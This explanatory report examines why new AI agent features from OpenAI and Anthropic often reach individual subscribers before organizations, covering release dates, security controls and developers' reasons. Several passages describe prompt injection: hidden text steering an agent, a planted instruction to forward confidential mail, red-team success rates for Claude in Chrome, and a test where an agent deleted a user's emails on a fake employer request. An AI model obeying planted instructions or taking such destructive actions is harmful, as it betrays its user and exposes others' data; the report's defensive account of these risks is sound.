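# Why new AI agent features often reach individual subscribers before organizations with security teams

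## What is an AI agent, and what does a security team add?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as clicking, making purchases, and sending or editing files, over several steps with limited supervision. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, sell agents to individual subscribers for a monthly fee and to organizations at a price per user. An individual subscriber chooses the settings and checks the results alone. A large organization can give both jobs to a security team, the staff who decide which software employees may use, set limits on it, and investigate when something goes wrong.

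A chatbot that only answers questions leaves its user to act on the answers. If a television drops in price a few weeks after someone buys it, a chatbot can explain how price matching works, but the buyer has to contact the store. OpenAI's personal agents, which the company calls dots, can also act. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices the lower price unprompted, checks the store's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

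*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, contrasts how chatbots and agents cause harm. A chatbot often does damage when a person acts on its output, for instance by running malicious code it wrote. An agent can do the damage directly, and the person who might have caught the mistake may not be watching.

The index counts a product as an agent only if it meets four conditions. It must do most of a task independently, though it may ask the user about critical decisions. It must pursue a high-level goal without step-by-step instructions, which in practice means making at least three tool calls (uses of an outside program, such as a search or a file edit) without help. It must be able to change things on a computer as well as describe them. Finally, it must handle vague instructions across a range of tasks.

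Twelve of the 30 products that passed were chat applications with tools attached, and five worked mainly through a browser or directly on a phone or computer. The other 13 were enterprise platforms that companies use to automate business processes, so agents are not inherently a consumer product. Staufer and colleagues rate the browser agents as riskier than chatbots that only search the web, because browser agents can run in the background, start when an event triggers them, and complete transactions.

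### Prompt injection

The language model inside an agent receives both the user's request and the contents of emails or web pages as text, and it cannot always tell the user's instructions from a stranger's. Prompt injection attacks exploit this by hiding instructions in content the agent reads, so that the agent follows the attacker instead of its user.

In a harmless version of this trick, someone emails a friend to suggest lunch on Thursday and adds, in white text on a white background, a request that any reply end with a fact about penguins. The friend sees only the invitation. The friend's agent, which drafts replies to the day's mail, also reads the hidden text, and if the trick works, its draft accepts lunch and ends with a penguin fact.

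Anthropic describes a worse case, in which an apparent vendor enquiry contains hidden instructions to forward confidential mail to an outside address before drafting replies. The user waits for the drafts and sees nothing odd. Browser agents are especially exposed because any page, advertisement or embedded document could contain such instructions, and a misled agent can take many actions. Anthropic trains its models to refuse planted instructions and uses programs called classifiers to scan incoming content for them, but states that no browser agent is immune.

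### Three kinds of plan

One person buys an individual plan, such as ChatGPT Plus or Pro or Claude Pro or Max, and configures it alone. No administrator can see what the agent did, but the subscriber has some controls. For example, users of Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, a browser extension that reads, clicks and navigates for them, can review the sites they have approved, revoke that approval and view their permission history. Some actions need the user's explicit permission whatever the settings.

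A small-team plan is a self-service plan for groups, with some shared administration. OpenAI offers ChatGPT Business to teams of 2 to 200 people, and Anthropic sells its Team plan to groups of 2 to 150. Both charge $25 a month for a standard seat, or $20 with annual billing. Someone in the group becomes the administrator, who can manage users, roles and access, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business overview*. In a firm of six, the administrator may be whoever set up the subscription.

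How much of members' work this administrator can see depends on the vendor. On ChatGPT Business, the administrator can see usage and spending, but members' chats stay private unless they share them, and the workspace has no data export, according to OpenAI's *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business*. By contrast, according to Anthropic's *Who owns and manages the data of my team?*, the Primary Owner of a Team or Enterprise account can request an export that may contain members' conversations and uploaded files.

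An enterprise plan is for organizations. It has central administration, compliance features (tools for showing an auditor, regulator or court what happened) and usually a negotiated contract, though Anthropic also sells its plan online, by credit card, to anyone who takes at least 20 seats. Buyers who go through the sales team need 50, but both groups get the same features, according to Anthropic's *What is the Enterprise plan?* A company of 20 with no security staff can therefore buy the full set of controls. A managed deployment is the use of an agent through accounts or devices that an organization's administrators configure and monitor, so the company would also need someone to do that work.

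### The controls

Several controls determine who has access. Single sign-on lets employees log in to all their software with one work account through their company's identity system. Automated account provisioning, often through a standard called SCIM, copies users and groups from that system and keeps them current as people join and leave. In ChatGPT Enterprise, this copying does not by itself give anyone access to the product, and OpenAI tells administrators to assign the groups to a workspace separately.

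Role-based access control gives people permissions according to their role. OpenAI's *What is the difference between different roles* describes the four roles that come with ChatGPT Enterprise. An ordinary member can chat, an admin can also invite and remove members, and only an owner can change how people sign in. Owners can also create custom roles, such as one that lets the finance department run an agent before anyone else can.

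A site allowlist names the websites an agent may visit, and a blocklist names those it may never visit. Anthropic lets the owners of Team and Enterprise accounts set both lists for Claude in Chrome and for the browser built into its desktop app. If an employee types a blocked address into the built-in browser, the page still loads with a warning banner, but Claude's tools do not work on it.

Device management software lets IT staff install programs and apply settings on company computers and phones. Administrators can use it to install Claude's extension for selected employees only, or to tie the extension to the company's account. They can configure Claude's desktop app the same way. According to Anthropic's *Enterprise configuration for Claude Desktop*, a policy on the machine overrides the app's own list of approved extensions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* has equivalent guides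 for the browser in ChatGPT's desktop app.

Administrators can check what happened in audit logs, which record who did what and when. A Compliance API lets an organization pull records of AI use into its own security and legal tools. Anthropic's version supplies activity logs, chat histories and file contents, which an investigator can filter by person and date. Data-loss prevention software detects sensitive material leaving an organization, such as client files or card numbers, and flags or blocks it. When OpenAI launched its Compliance API, it announced eight integrations with companies that make such software or tools for collecting legal evidence. The API supplies records of past conversations, so a tool that relies on it alone can flag a leak only after it happens.

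SOC 2 and ISO 27001 concern the vendor. A SOC 2 report is an independent accountant's opinion on a service company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and an outside body certifies that a company meets it. OpenAI displays badges for both, and corporate buyers often ask for both before signing a contract. They are evidence that the vendor runs an orderly operation, but they provide very little information about whether its agent will follow instructions hidden in an email.

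### Paying an invoice

Suppose a homeowner asks an agent to find the roofer's invoice in their inbox and pay it. The invoice is for $1,400 and links to a card payment page. The agent could pick last year's invoice or pay twice. The email could also be a fake from someone who saw the scaffolding, or contain hidden text that sends the agent to a different payment page.

On a personal account, the subscriber alone decides whether the agent may read the inbox and which sites it may use. This decision is the first chance to prevent a mistake, but the subscriber makes it before any specific problem has come up. Nobody is watching when the agent later reads an email, so if the message contains a prompt injection, only the model's training and the developer's classifiers can stop the agent from following it.

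Individual subscribers get a proper look at what an agent is doing when it makes a payment. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026, at first only for Pro subscribers in the United States, and promises a security check for every purchase (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (2026), the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. The payment network issues a token in place of the card number, so neither the agent nor the business receives the real one.

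This check should catch a bill for $14,000, but it is much less likely to catch a fake roofer who asks for the right amount. It may also not last in this form, because OpenAI expects users to eventually let the agent handle purchases entirely, within limits on spending, category or time. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) describes similar plans for spending caps and merchant restrictions, with business invoices as a possible later use.

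Banks and merchants can also stop a payment. Their fraud systems sometimes decline legitimate purchases because an agent made them, and Constantin reports that Schwab and JPMorgan are blocking AI agents.

If the money goes to the wrong place, the householder has to notice, perhaps from a card statement or when the real roofer calls. Wallet keeps a record of what the user approved, which helps establish what happened but could also count against a user who denies authorizing the payment. Banks already worry about that kind of dispute, as well as agents that buy the wrong thing or spend too much, according to Fortune (2026). Visa told Fortune it would handle disputes over agents' purchases under essentially its usual rules, so the card issuer may be able to reverse the payment. Money sent by bank transfer would generally be harder to recover.

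Suppose the same invoice goes to a company with 300 employees, where an accounts clerk asks the agent to handle it. Before the email arrives, administrators have already decided which roles may run an agent and which apps it can connect to. SiliconANGLE reports that administrators of ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for office tasks, can also decide in advance which sensitive actions it may take. If the company uses Claude in Chrome with an allowlist of known suppliers and its own bank, and the link goes to a fraudster's payment page, the agent cannot act on that page, even if nobody recognizes it as fake. However, the allowlist does not stop a fake invoice that asks for a transfer through the company's real bank.

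When the agent reads the email, the company is hardly better off than the householder, because the model may well be the same one and just as susceptible to hidden text. At the approval stage, the clerk can miss what the householder missed. A well-run company will also have a list of approved suppliers and a second person who signs off large payments, but those are ordinary finance rules that a company can have without any AI plan.

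A security team makes a bigger difference after the payment has gone through. With audit logs and a Compliance API, it can find the unusual payment even if the clerk never notices it. If the records are detailed enough, it can trace which page the agent opened and check whether colleagues' agents met the same email. It can then block the site for everyone and suspend the agent for a whole department. The company still has to go to its bank or card issuer to try to recover the $1,400, just as the householder does.

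A six-person firm on ChatGPT Business falls between an individual subscriber and an organization with a security team. Its administrator can remove a user and see how many credits the agent used, but cannot open the clerk's chat to find out why the money went where it did.

The 300-person company has these advantages only if controls were ready when the agent arrived and somebody had used them. Anthropic turns Claude in Chrome on by default for most Team and Enterprise customers, and it recommends but does not require a restrictive allowlist. The householder has only their own attention, the developer's safeguards and any protection from their card issuer. When a developer releases a new agent to individuals first, they rely on those defences while its faults are still being discovered. Some agents have been released this way, and others went to organizations first. How common is it to release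 agents to individuals first, why does it happen, and does it move risk onto the people least able to manage it?

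## Do agent features really reach individuals first?

Many agent features reach individuals first, but the order varies. Between July 2025 and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released several agents to individual subscribers days or months before large organizations could use them. OpenAI released two others to its top individual plan and its enterprise plan on the same day, and both companies sell some agents only to organizations.

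Both companies publish dated release notes that name the plans each feature reached. These dates give the access lag, the number of days from a feature's first release on individual plans to its first release on enterprise plans. The lag is negative if enterprise plans had the feature first.

The dates below for Anthropic's agents come from the company's *Release notes* and the dated updates to its *Cowork*. The dates for OpenAI's agents come from that company's *ChatGPT release notes*, *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*, *ChatGPT agent* (2025) and *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026).

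| Agent or feature | First individual plan | First enterprise plan | Access lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | July 17, 2025 | August 8, 2025 | 22 days | OpenAI |
| Claude in Chrome | August 26, 2025 | December 18, 2025 | 114 days | Anthropic |
| Cowork | January 12, 2026 | January 23, 2026 | 11 days | Anthropic |
| Dispatch | March 17, 2026 | No dated release | Unknown | Anthropic |
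| Computer use in Cowork | March 23, 2026 | No dated release | Unknown | Anthropic |
| Workspace agents | None announced | April 22, 2026 | Organizations only | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT Sites | July 9, 2026 | June 2, 2026, off by default | −37 days | OpenAI |
| Claude Tag | None announced | June 23, 2026 | Organizations only | Anthropic |
| ChatGPT Work | July 9, 2026 | July 9, 2026, off by default | 0 days | OpenAI |
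| Presence | None announced | July 22, 2026 | Organizations only | OpenAI |
| Dots | September 29, 2026 | September 29, 2026, off by default | 0 days | OpenAI |
| Team tasks and @ChatGPT | None announced | September 29, 2026 | Organizations only | OpenAI |
| Claude Duet | October 21, 2026 | None by November 6, 2026 | Still open | Anthropic |

Six of the 13 launches have release dates for both individuals and organizations. Individuals got the feature first in three of them, organizations got it first in one, and both got it on the same day in two. Of the other seven, three have a release date only for individuals and four only for organizations. Including those seven, individuals led in six launches and organizations in five.

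### Agents that started with individuals

ChatGPT agent can research a question across websites and connected email, fill in forms and edit spreadsheets. On launch day, MacRumors (2025) reported that Pro subscribers would get it by that evening, Plus and Team subscribers within a few days, and Enterprise and Education customers after some weeks. Enterprise customers got it 22 days after launch.

Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, has the longest lag in the table, but many individuals waited as long as organizations did. Anthropic began with 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan. It raised the number to 10,000 on September 16, 2025, let in the rest of the Max waiting list on September 29, and opened the extension to every Max subscriber on November 24. On December 18, it added Pro, its cheaper plan for individuals, at the same time as Team and Enterprise. The lag is 114 days counted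 from the first 1,000 subscribers, but 24 days counted from the day every Max subscriber had access.

In those months, Anthropic switched the extension's default model twice and let Claude work across several tabs at once. In November it added recurring tasks and a mode in which the user approves a plan once and Claude carries it out without asking again. Early Max subscribers used versions that organizations never had. By the time organizations got the extension, it came with a company-wide off switch and lists of allowed and blocked sites.

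Anthropic moved much faster with Cowork, an agent in Claude's desktop app that can read, edit and create files in a folder the user chooses. Max subscribers got it first, Pro subscribers four days later, and Team and Enterprise customers a week after that. Anthropic labeled all three releases research previews, so it offered Cowork to organizations before the product was finished. When Cowork came to the web and phones in July 2026, Max subscribers again got it first, with other plans to follow over several weeks.

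Two additions to Cowork also started with individuals. Dispatch lets someone use a phone to give Claude tasks that it carries out on their computer. Six days after releasing Dispatch, Anthropic let Pro and Max subscribers give Claude control of the computer, so that it could open files, point, click and navigate the screen. This gives the agent far more access than a single folder does. Organizations got Cowork after 11 days, but they waited longer for some features that individual plans already had.

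It is unclear how much longer organizations waited for computer use. One Anthropic help page describes it as a beta for Pro, Max and Ultra, all individual plans. Another Anthropic page, for Team and Enterprise customers, has a section on computer use and warns that it does not work in some Cowork tasks. Organizations therefore seem to have it in some form, but Anthropic's release notes do not record when they got it.

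Claude Duet is a separate app in which Claude works as a proactive agent that can start tasks without being asked. Anthropic opened it to Pro and Max subscribers as a research preview. Two weeks later, the company had not listed a version for organizations.

Anthropic and OpenAI also sell financial features to individuals that are not in the table. Anthropic's Personal Finance, launched on November 5, 2026 for individual plans in the United States, lets people link their bank, credit card, loan and investment accounts to Claude, which can then show balances and spending and answer questions about them. The information is sensitive, but a system that only answers questions about it is not an agent. ChatGPT Wallet is closer to an agent feature, because a dot can use it to buy things. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended Wallet to Plus subscribers in the United States on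 December 2. Developers have an obvious reason to offer household finance tools to individuals first, so these launches are weak evidence about how developers order their launches in general.

### Same-day launches with different defaults

OpenAI released its two biggest agents of 2026, ChatGPT Work and dots, to Pro and Enterprise customers on the same day. Pro subscribers could use them as soon as the rollout reached their accounts, but Enterprise employees needed an administrator to switch them on.

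On the web and on phones, Pro, Enterprise and Education customers got ChatGPT Work first, and Plus and Business customers got it over the next few days. An Enterprise customer could therefore get it before someone on a $20 Plus plan.

For the first two weeks, though, Work was off by default in Enterprise accounts on the web and phones. Administrators could use that time to try it or opt out before it turned on automatically. According to OpenAI, it was on by default by July 23. If nobody at a company changed the settings, employees waited 14 days longer than Pro subscribers. This order did not apply to the ChatGPT desktop app, where Work was available on every plan from the start, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows*.

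News reports differ on who could use dots first. Ortiz writes that only Pro subscribers had them at launch. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, names both Pro and Business Premium, the more expensive version of OpenAI's small-team plan. OpenAI's release notes for September 29 also list both plans, along with Enterprise access as a beta that was off by default.

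OpenAI's account is the best of the three. It is the most complete, and in the same entry OpenAI promised that use of dots would not count toward the allowances of Pro, Business or Enterprise users for the first month. That promise would make little sense if Enterprise customers had no access. Ortiz's version does hold for personal accounts. Keverenge (2026) explains in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that anyone who wanted a dot on a personal account had to buy Pro, which starts at $100 a month.

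*OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (Dent, 2026) reports that OpenAI was testing dots on the $20 plan by November 20. On December 2, OpenAI announced that dots were available on Plus and both versions of Business, and enabled by default on Enterprise. The same announcement extended them to the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, where Pro subscribers had not had access at launch. A Pro subscriber in London waited 64 days longer than one in New York.

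| Plan | Dots on September 29, 2026 | Dots on December 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Plus | No | Yes |
| Pro | Yes, outside the EEA, UK and Switzerland | Yes |
| Business Standard | No | Yes |
| Business Premium | Yes | Yes |
| Enterprise | Beta, off by default | On by default |

The access lag for dots is zero, because Enterprise administrators could switch them on from the first day. The lag is 64 days if measured to the announcement that dots were on by default. A company that enabled the beta in September was barely behind Pro subscribers, while one that left the settings alone was about two months behind. OpenAI has not published how many companies did each.

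Who runs into an agent's early faults depends more on the default than on the launch date. An individual subscriber can use a feature the day it arrives, while an organization's administrator and employees can get access months apart. Some features also reach individuals separately. On October 28, for example, OpenAI let Pro subscribers in the United States exchange text messages with their dots, a month after the agents launched.

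### Expensive plans and small teams

The table uses the earliest date on any individual plan, which is often the date for an expensive one. Plus subscribers got dots 64 days after Pro subscribers did, and Claude Pro subscribers got Claude in Chrome 114 days after the first Max subscribers. Anthropic's cheaper plan has also received smaller features later than organizations did. In August 2025 the company gave Max, Team and Enterprise customers, but not Pro customers, the ability to search their past conversations. That November it offered Claude for Excel to the same three plans.

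There are exceptions. Pro and Max subscribers got computer use and Duet on the same day, and Plus subscribers had ChatGPT agent well before Enterprise customers. Meta did not require an expensive plan for its agent. Riley reports that the company released Muse, a personal agent that runs on its own cloud computer, in the United States on September 8, 2026. Meta says most uses are free, and it sells subscriptions to heavier users.

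A high price limits how many people use an agent while it is new, but it does not ensure that they can manage the risks. Someone may pay $100 a month because they understand software well, or because they run a busy shop and want help with the paperwork.

Small-team plans matter here because a firm with six employees rarely has a security team. OpenAI often treats these plans more like individual ones. It released ChatGPT agent to Team, now called Business, at about the same time as Plus and roughly three weeks before Enterprise. On May 29, 2026, it let Business customers use Codex, its coding agent, to see, click and type in Windows programs, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* release notes. Enterprise customers got the feature 13 days later.

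OpenAI also sets different defaults for Business and Enterprise customers. On June 2, it released ChatGPT Sites, a tool for building and hosting small websites and apps, to both, but turned it on by default only for Business customers. ChatGPT Work was an exception to the usual release order, since Business customers got it on the web a few days after Enterprise administrators did.

Anthropic, by contrast, released Claude in Chrome to Team and Enterprise customers on the same day, and did the same with Cowork. The six-person firm therefore tends to get new agents soon after individuals do if it buys from OpenAI, and at the same time as large companies if it buys from Anthropic.

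### Agents that started with organizations

Developers sometimes try out unfinished agents on organizations. OpenAI announced workspace agents in April 2026 and first released them as a research preview for its Business, Enterprise, Education and Teachers plans. It later made them generally available on the first three. A team builds one agent for a job that several people do, and the agent works within permissions set by their organization. OpenAI's sales staff, for instance, use one that gathers details from call notes, researches and qualifies new leads, and drafts follow-up emails in each salesperson's inbox.

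Anthropic's Claude Tag lets people on Team and Enterprise plans mention Claude in a Slack conversation, give it a task and do other work in the meantime. OpenAI released a similar feature for Enterprise customers on September 29. Employees can mention @ChatGPT in a Slack or Microsoft Teams channel, where it uses tools that an administrator has connected, and everyone in the conversation sees its replies. On the same day, OpenAI introduced team tasks, which are recurring jobs that colleagues manage together. For example, a team might have ChatGPT post a weekly project update to a channel, which continues even when the person who set it up is away.

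OpenAI Presence is even less like a personal subscription. OpenAI (2026) sells it to companies that want agents to answer questions, resolve problems and take approved actions for customers or staff. According to OpenAI, access depends on whether the work is suitable, whether the customer is ready, and how many projects OpenAI can take on.

The public can still talk to these agents. OpenAI uses Presence to run its own telephone support line, which people in the United States, Canada and Australia can call without a ChatGPT account. The line handles routine questions but cannot submit requests or transfer callers to a person. Individuals may therefore be the first to talk to an agent that an organization bought, although here the organization controls what the agent can do.

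ChatGPT Sites is the only feature in the table that organizations got before individuals. From June 2, 2026, Enterprise and Business customers could build sites, but only for people in their own workspace. On July 9, OpenAI let them publish to the open web and began offering Sites to Pro subscribers. The 37-day lead overstates how early Enterprise employees got access, because they could use Sites in June only if an administrator had turned it on. In October, OpenAI was still giving some Enterprise administrators a preview period before their staff had access.

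### Does the type of agent explain the order?

One possible explanation is that agents acting on a single person's accounts start with individuals, while agents that need a shared workspace start with organizations. The table fits this fairly well. In all six cases where individuals got the agent first, it works in one person's browser, files, computer or accounts. In four of the five cases where organizations got it first, it serves a team or a company's customers. The fifth, Sites, is harder to classify because one person can build a website alone.

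Half of this pattern is nearly true by definition. An agent that helps colleagues in a Slack channel is useless to someone without colleagues, so OpenAI and Anthropic had little choice but to launch it to organizations. Agents that could have gone first to either individuals or organizations are better evidence.

Dots provide the best comparison because OpenAI announced two kinds on the same day. *Introducing dots* presents a personal assistant and "specialist dots" for organizations. A personal dot works through its owner's apps and, with permission, on its owner's laptop. A specialist dot has its own identity and credentials, which an employer provides for a single job. According to Riley, OpenAI tested specialist dots on purchasing and invoices inside the company. Pro subscribers got the personal version at once, while employers begin with a small pilot of the specialist version that OpenAI's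 engineers help design.

This comparison also suggests that it is better to distinguish personal agents from workplace agents by whose permissions they use than by where they appear, since people can message their personal dots in Slack and Teams. If an agent uses one person's logins, that person can authorize it alone. If it has its own credentials, or uses connections that a whole team shares, somebody has to decide what it may do on the organization's behalf, and an individual plan has nobody in that role.

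However, the type of agent does not determine who gets access first. ChatGPT Work and dots both act for one person, yet OpenAI offered them to Enterprise administrators on the first day. Features that are not agents can even reach organizations first. Claude's memory is a personal feature that carries details from one person's past chats into new ones. Anthropic gave it to Team customers on September 11, 2025, and to Enterprise customers a week later. Max subscribers got it on October 23, and free users in March 2026. On the measure used for agents, memory has an access lag of −35 days.

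The delay for organizations may also be shrinking. OpenAI's Enterprise customers waited 22 days for ChatGPT agent in 2025, but in 2026 their administrators had immediate access to Work and dots. Anthropic's lag fell from 114 days for Claude in Chrome to 11 for Cowork. But Anthropic has since released computer use and Duet to individuals without publishing a date for organizations. Five lags from two companies are too few to establish a trend.

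### How the choice of launches affects the result

A different selection could easily reverse the count of six to five. Dispatch and computer use are parts of Cowork, so counting all three as one product would reduce the individuals' total to four. Listing team tasks and @ChatGPT separately and giving specialist dots their own row would raise the organizations' total to seven. Each feature's date is more informative than the totals.

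The table also covers only two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Both sell to individuals and organizations and record which plans got each feature, so their lags are easy to calculate. Many other developers serve mainly one group. Adding the enterprise platforms in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* would shift the balance toward organizations, and adding Muse would shift it toward individuals. The table also omits Perplexity, Google and Microsoft, and Microsoft sells much of its software through employers.

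Some of OpenAI's older agents are absent too. The company moved the main functions of Operator, an agent that used a web browser, into ChatGPT agent in July 2025. It later scheduled its Atlas browser to stop working on August 9, 2026, and moved browser-based agents into ChatGPT and Codex. Leaving out discontinued products would bias the comparison if most of them had reached the same group first, whether individuals or organizations.

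Duet has no access lag yet because organizations do not have it. An average of the known lags would leave out Duet and computer use, making organizations' waits look shorter than they have been. Waiting for more data may not help, because Anthropic may never offer Duet to organizations in its present form.

Finally, release notes record public launches, but some customers get agents earlier through private tests. Riley describes an outside tester whose dot found that he had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it. He appears to have been self-employed, but large companies also join private trials. If a bank had tested an agent for months under a confidential agreement, the table would still show it getting access late.

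## Why do developers start with individual subscribers?

When OpenAI and Anthropic explain why they release an agent to a small group first, they usually say either that agents use a lot of computing power or that early users find problems their own tests miss. Both are good reasons to start small, but the small group could just as well consist of companies. Other explanations address the choice of individuals more directly. One person can subscribe without going through a purchasing department. Developers can usually train their models on individuals' data by default, and they are competing for people who may choose one personal agent and keep it.

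### Scarce computing power

Each dot carries out tasks on its own cloud computer, as Forlini (2026) explains in *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'*, so it can use computing power while its owner is doing something else. Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer business, told reporters that dots are "on the compute heavy side." Subscribers pay the same monthly fee however much computing power their agents use, so a developer that is short of it has reason to start with its most expensive plans.

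Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave this as one of his reasons when Ortiz asked why dots had started with Pro subscribers. OpenAI's later actions support his explanation. At first, dots ran every task on GPT-6 Astra, a large and expensive model. In early November, OpenAI began sending some tasks to a smaller model. Later that month it released GPT-6.2 Sol, which by OpenAI's own measurements costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the harder everyday tasks. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI opened dots to Plus subscribers on December 2 and credited the gains in efficiency. Fry had already said a month earlier that wider access would depend on such gains.

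On the day it launched dots, OpenAI introduced a $500 monthly plan with the highest usage allowance and cut the allowance on its $200 plan without lowering the price (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*). Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI’s new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck*, took the new prices as a sign that a shortage of computing power was holding the company back.

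Developers can also ration computing power without keeping anyone out. SpaceX's personal agent, Grok Bot, had 800,000 paid weekly users by early November, according to *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Elon Musk said that it cost far too much to run relative to revenue, and suggested that SpaceX was giving it less computing power, so that users reached their limits sooner. OpenAI could have given Plus subscribers a dot with a small allowance in September, but it chose to make them wait, which suggests that computing power was only part of the reason.

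Individual subscribers can also be expensive to serve. TechSpot's *A $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of what OpenAI might spend on someone who used that plan to its limits. Most subscribers presumably use far less. But an agent that uses a lot of computing power is less of a financial risk with a company that pays for extra usage than with an enthusiast on a flat fee, and OpenAI already charges Business workspaces credits for some agent work beyond their included allowance. If the cost of computing were the only concern, developers might well start with organizations.

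### Learning from early users

When Anthropic began its pilot of Claude in Chrome, it said in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* that internal tests cannot reproduce the requests people make, the sites they visit or the way malicious content appears in practice. It planned to learn from real use and improve its models, its classifiers and the permissions it offers users.

Anthropic also said it wanted testers who were comfortable with Claude acting in their browsers and whose setups were not "safety-critical or otherwise sensitive." This is the most direct reason either company has given for preferring individuals. The condition would exclude a hospital or a bank but might allow a freelance illustrator. It would also exclude many individuals, because a personal browser is often logged in to a bank and a doctor's website. Anthropic advised testers to avoid financial, legal and medical sites, and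 blocked Claude from financial services sites.

Anthropic opened the extension to every Max subscriber that November and said that better resistance to prompt injection had informed the decision. The explanation fits this launch well, because the company had something to learn and widened access only after learning some of it.

Anthropic said it was releasing Cowork early to learn what people used it for, and it also wanted to find out what could go wrong. The company had expected developers to use Claude Code, its coding agent, for coding, but they were soon using it for almost everything else, which led to Cowork. Anthropic describes releasing early as its usual method. Its announcement of Labs, its group for experimental products, describes trying unpolished versions on early users, then turning the successful ones into products that customers can rely on. The method has also paid well,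 as Claude Code went from a research preview to a billion-dollar product in six months.

OpenAI gave a similar account of dots, describing Pro subscribers as power users and early adopters who had helped make the agent more reliable before Plus subscribers got it. Altman also said OpenAI limited the launch to help both the company and its users learn how people really use dots.

Power users are an unrepresentative sample, though. Someone who pays $100 a month for ChatGPT probably gives clearer instructions than most people and notices sooner when an agent goes wrong. OpenAI can learn which tasks fail by watching these users, but it can learn much less about how a distracted parent on a $20 plan will respond to the tenth approval request of the day.

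### Are early users test subjects?

OpenAI has long made a broader version of this argument, under the name iterative deployment. In early 2023 the company argued that no laboratory can foresee all the ways people will use or abuse a system, so developers should release increasingly capable systems in stages and learn from each release. Altman added that gradual change would give the public and governments time to understand the technology and write rules for it.

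One objection to starting with individual subscribers is that it turns customers into test subjects. They pay for an unfinished product and bear the losses when it fails, while the developer and its later customers get most of the benefit. Anthropic's own tests of Claude in Chrome show the risk to early users. The company tried 123 attacks across 29 scenarios, with the agent set to work without asking for most approvals. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new defenses and 11.2% of the time with them. Anthropic let 1,000 people start using the extension, though it said it wanted to get the rate much closer to zero before a wide release.

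In Anthropic's defense, those people had volunteered, and the company had published the failure rate. The 11.2% figure is the share of deliberate attacks that worked, and most web pages contain no attack, so the risk to each volunteer was lower than the figure might suggest. Some defenses had worked better, cutting the success rate of four kinds of browser-specific attack, such as hidden form fields, from 35.7% to zero. Anthropic also pointed out that other browser agents were already appearing. If it had waited, its subscribers might have used a rival's agent, and Anthropic would have learned less about how to protect them.

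Volunteers can accept risks only for themselves, but their inboxes also contain other people's messages. A tester's sister, for example, never agreed to let an experimental agent read her messages. Medical trials have independent reviewers who can stop an experiment, whereas Anthropic decided for itself when its pilot was safe enough to expand.

Starting with individual subscribers is harder to justify if the developer could have learned the same things more safely. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, an email posing as a message from an employer asked for a mailbox to be cleaned up, and Claude deleted the user's emails without checking. Anthropic found that weakness without putting a customer's mail at risk and built a defense against it before the pilot. Real users are most useful for revealing attacks and habits that nobody thought to test, which justifies a small pilot much better than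 a wide release. A thousand people who joined a waiting list knew they were testing something, but a subscriber who finds a dot in the ChatGPT app may have no idea how new it is.

### Buying without a purchasing department

A developer that wants feedback within a week will get more of it from individuals than from large organizations. An individual can read about an agent, pay by card and start using it within an hour. A large organization may need its security staff to review the product, its lawyers to read the contract and a manager to approve the spending. Even an existing customer with nothing new to buy may want to review a feature before employees get it if the feature can click and send things.

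Workplace technology has often spread from individuals to their employers. After 2007, many employees took iPhones to work before their IT departments supported them, and file-sharing services such as Dropbox reached offices through people who already used them at home. By the time an employer decided whether to allow such a product, some of its staff were usually already using it.

OpenAI also released ChatGPT to the public first, on November 30, 2022, and launched ChatGPT Enterprise about nine months later, on August 28, 2023. According to ITPro's *ChatGPT Enterprise launches with enhanced data security and record performance*, companies including Apple had banned employees from using ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI might keep sensitive information for training. The enterprise version was meant to ease such worries. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Intros ChatGPT for Enterprises* (2023) lists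 its features, including single sign-on, a console for managing many members at once, a usage dashboard, and domain verification, which lets a company prove that it owns its web domain.

ChatGPT's access lag was 271 days partly because OpenAI had no enterprise plan to sell. OpenAI now has enterprise customers and can offer them a new agent the day the agent is ready. This may be why the access lags for agents in 2025 and 2026 have all been much shorter.

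### Training on individuals' data

Developers usually have more freedom to train on an individual's data than on an organization's. OpenAI trains its models on people's ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out, according to its policy *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026. But it does not train on data from Business, Enterprise or Education accounts, or from software that customers build on its models, unless the customer agrees. On a managed account, the administrator makes that choice and can share an employee's data with OpenAI for training, according to OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account*.

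Anthropic and Google drew the same line in late 2025, with some differences in how individuals could refuse.

| Developer | Individual plans | Organizations' plans |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2026 | Trains unless the user opts out | No training unless the organization opts in |
| Anthropic, late 2025 | Trains if the user accepts a preselected setting | No training by default |
| Google, late 2025 | Uses chats to improve its AI unless the user turns off saved activity | No training of general models without the customer's permission |

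An agent's records may be more useful for training than a chatbot's. They show which buttons the agent pressed, where it got stuck and how the user corrected it, and ordinary web pages contain little of this information. They can also reveal more about the user, so it matters whether the default training setting covers them.

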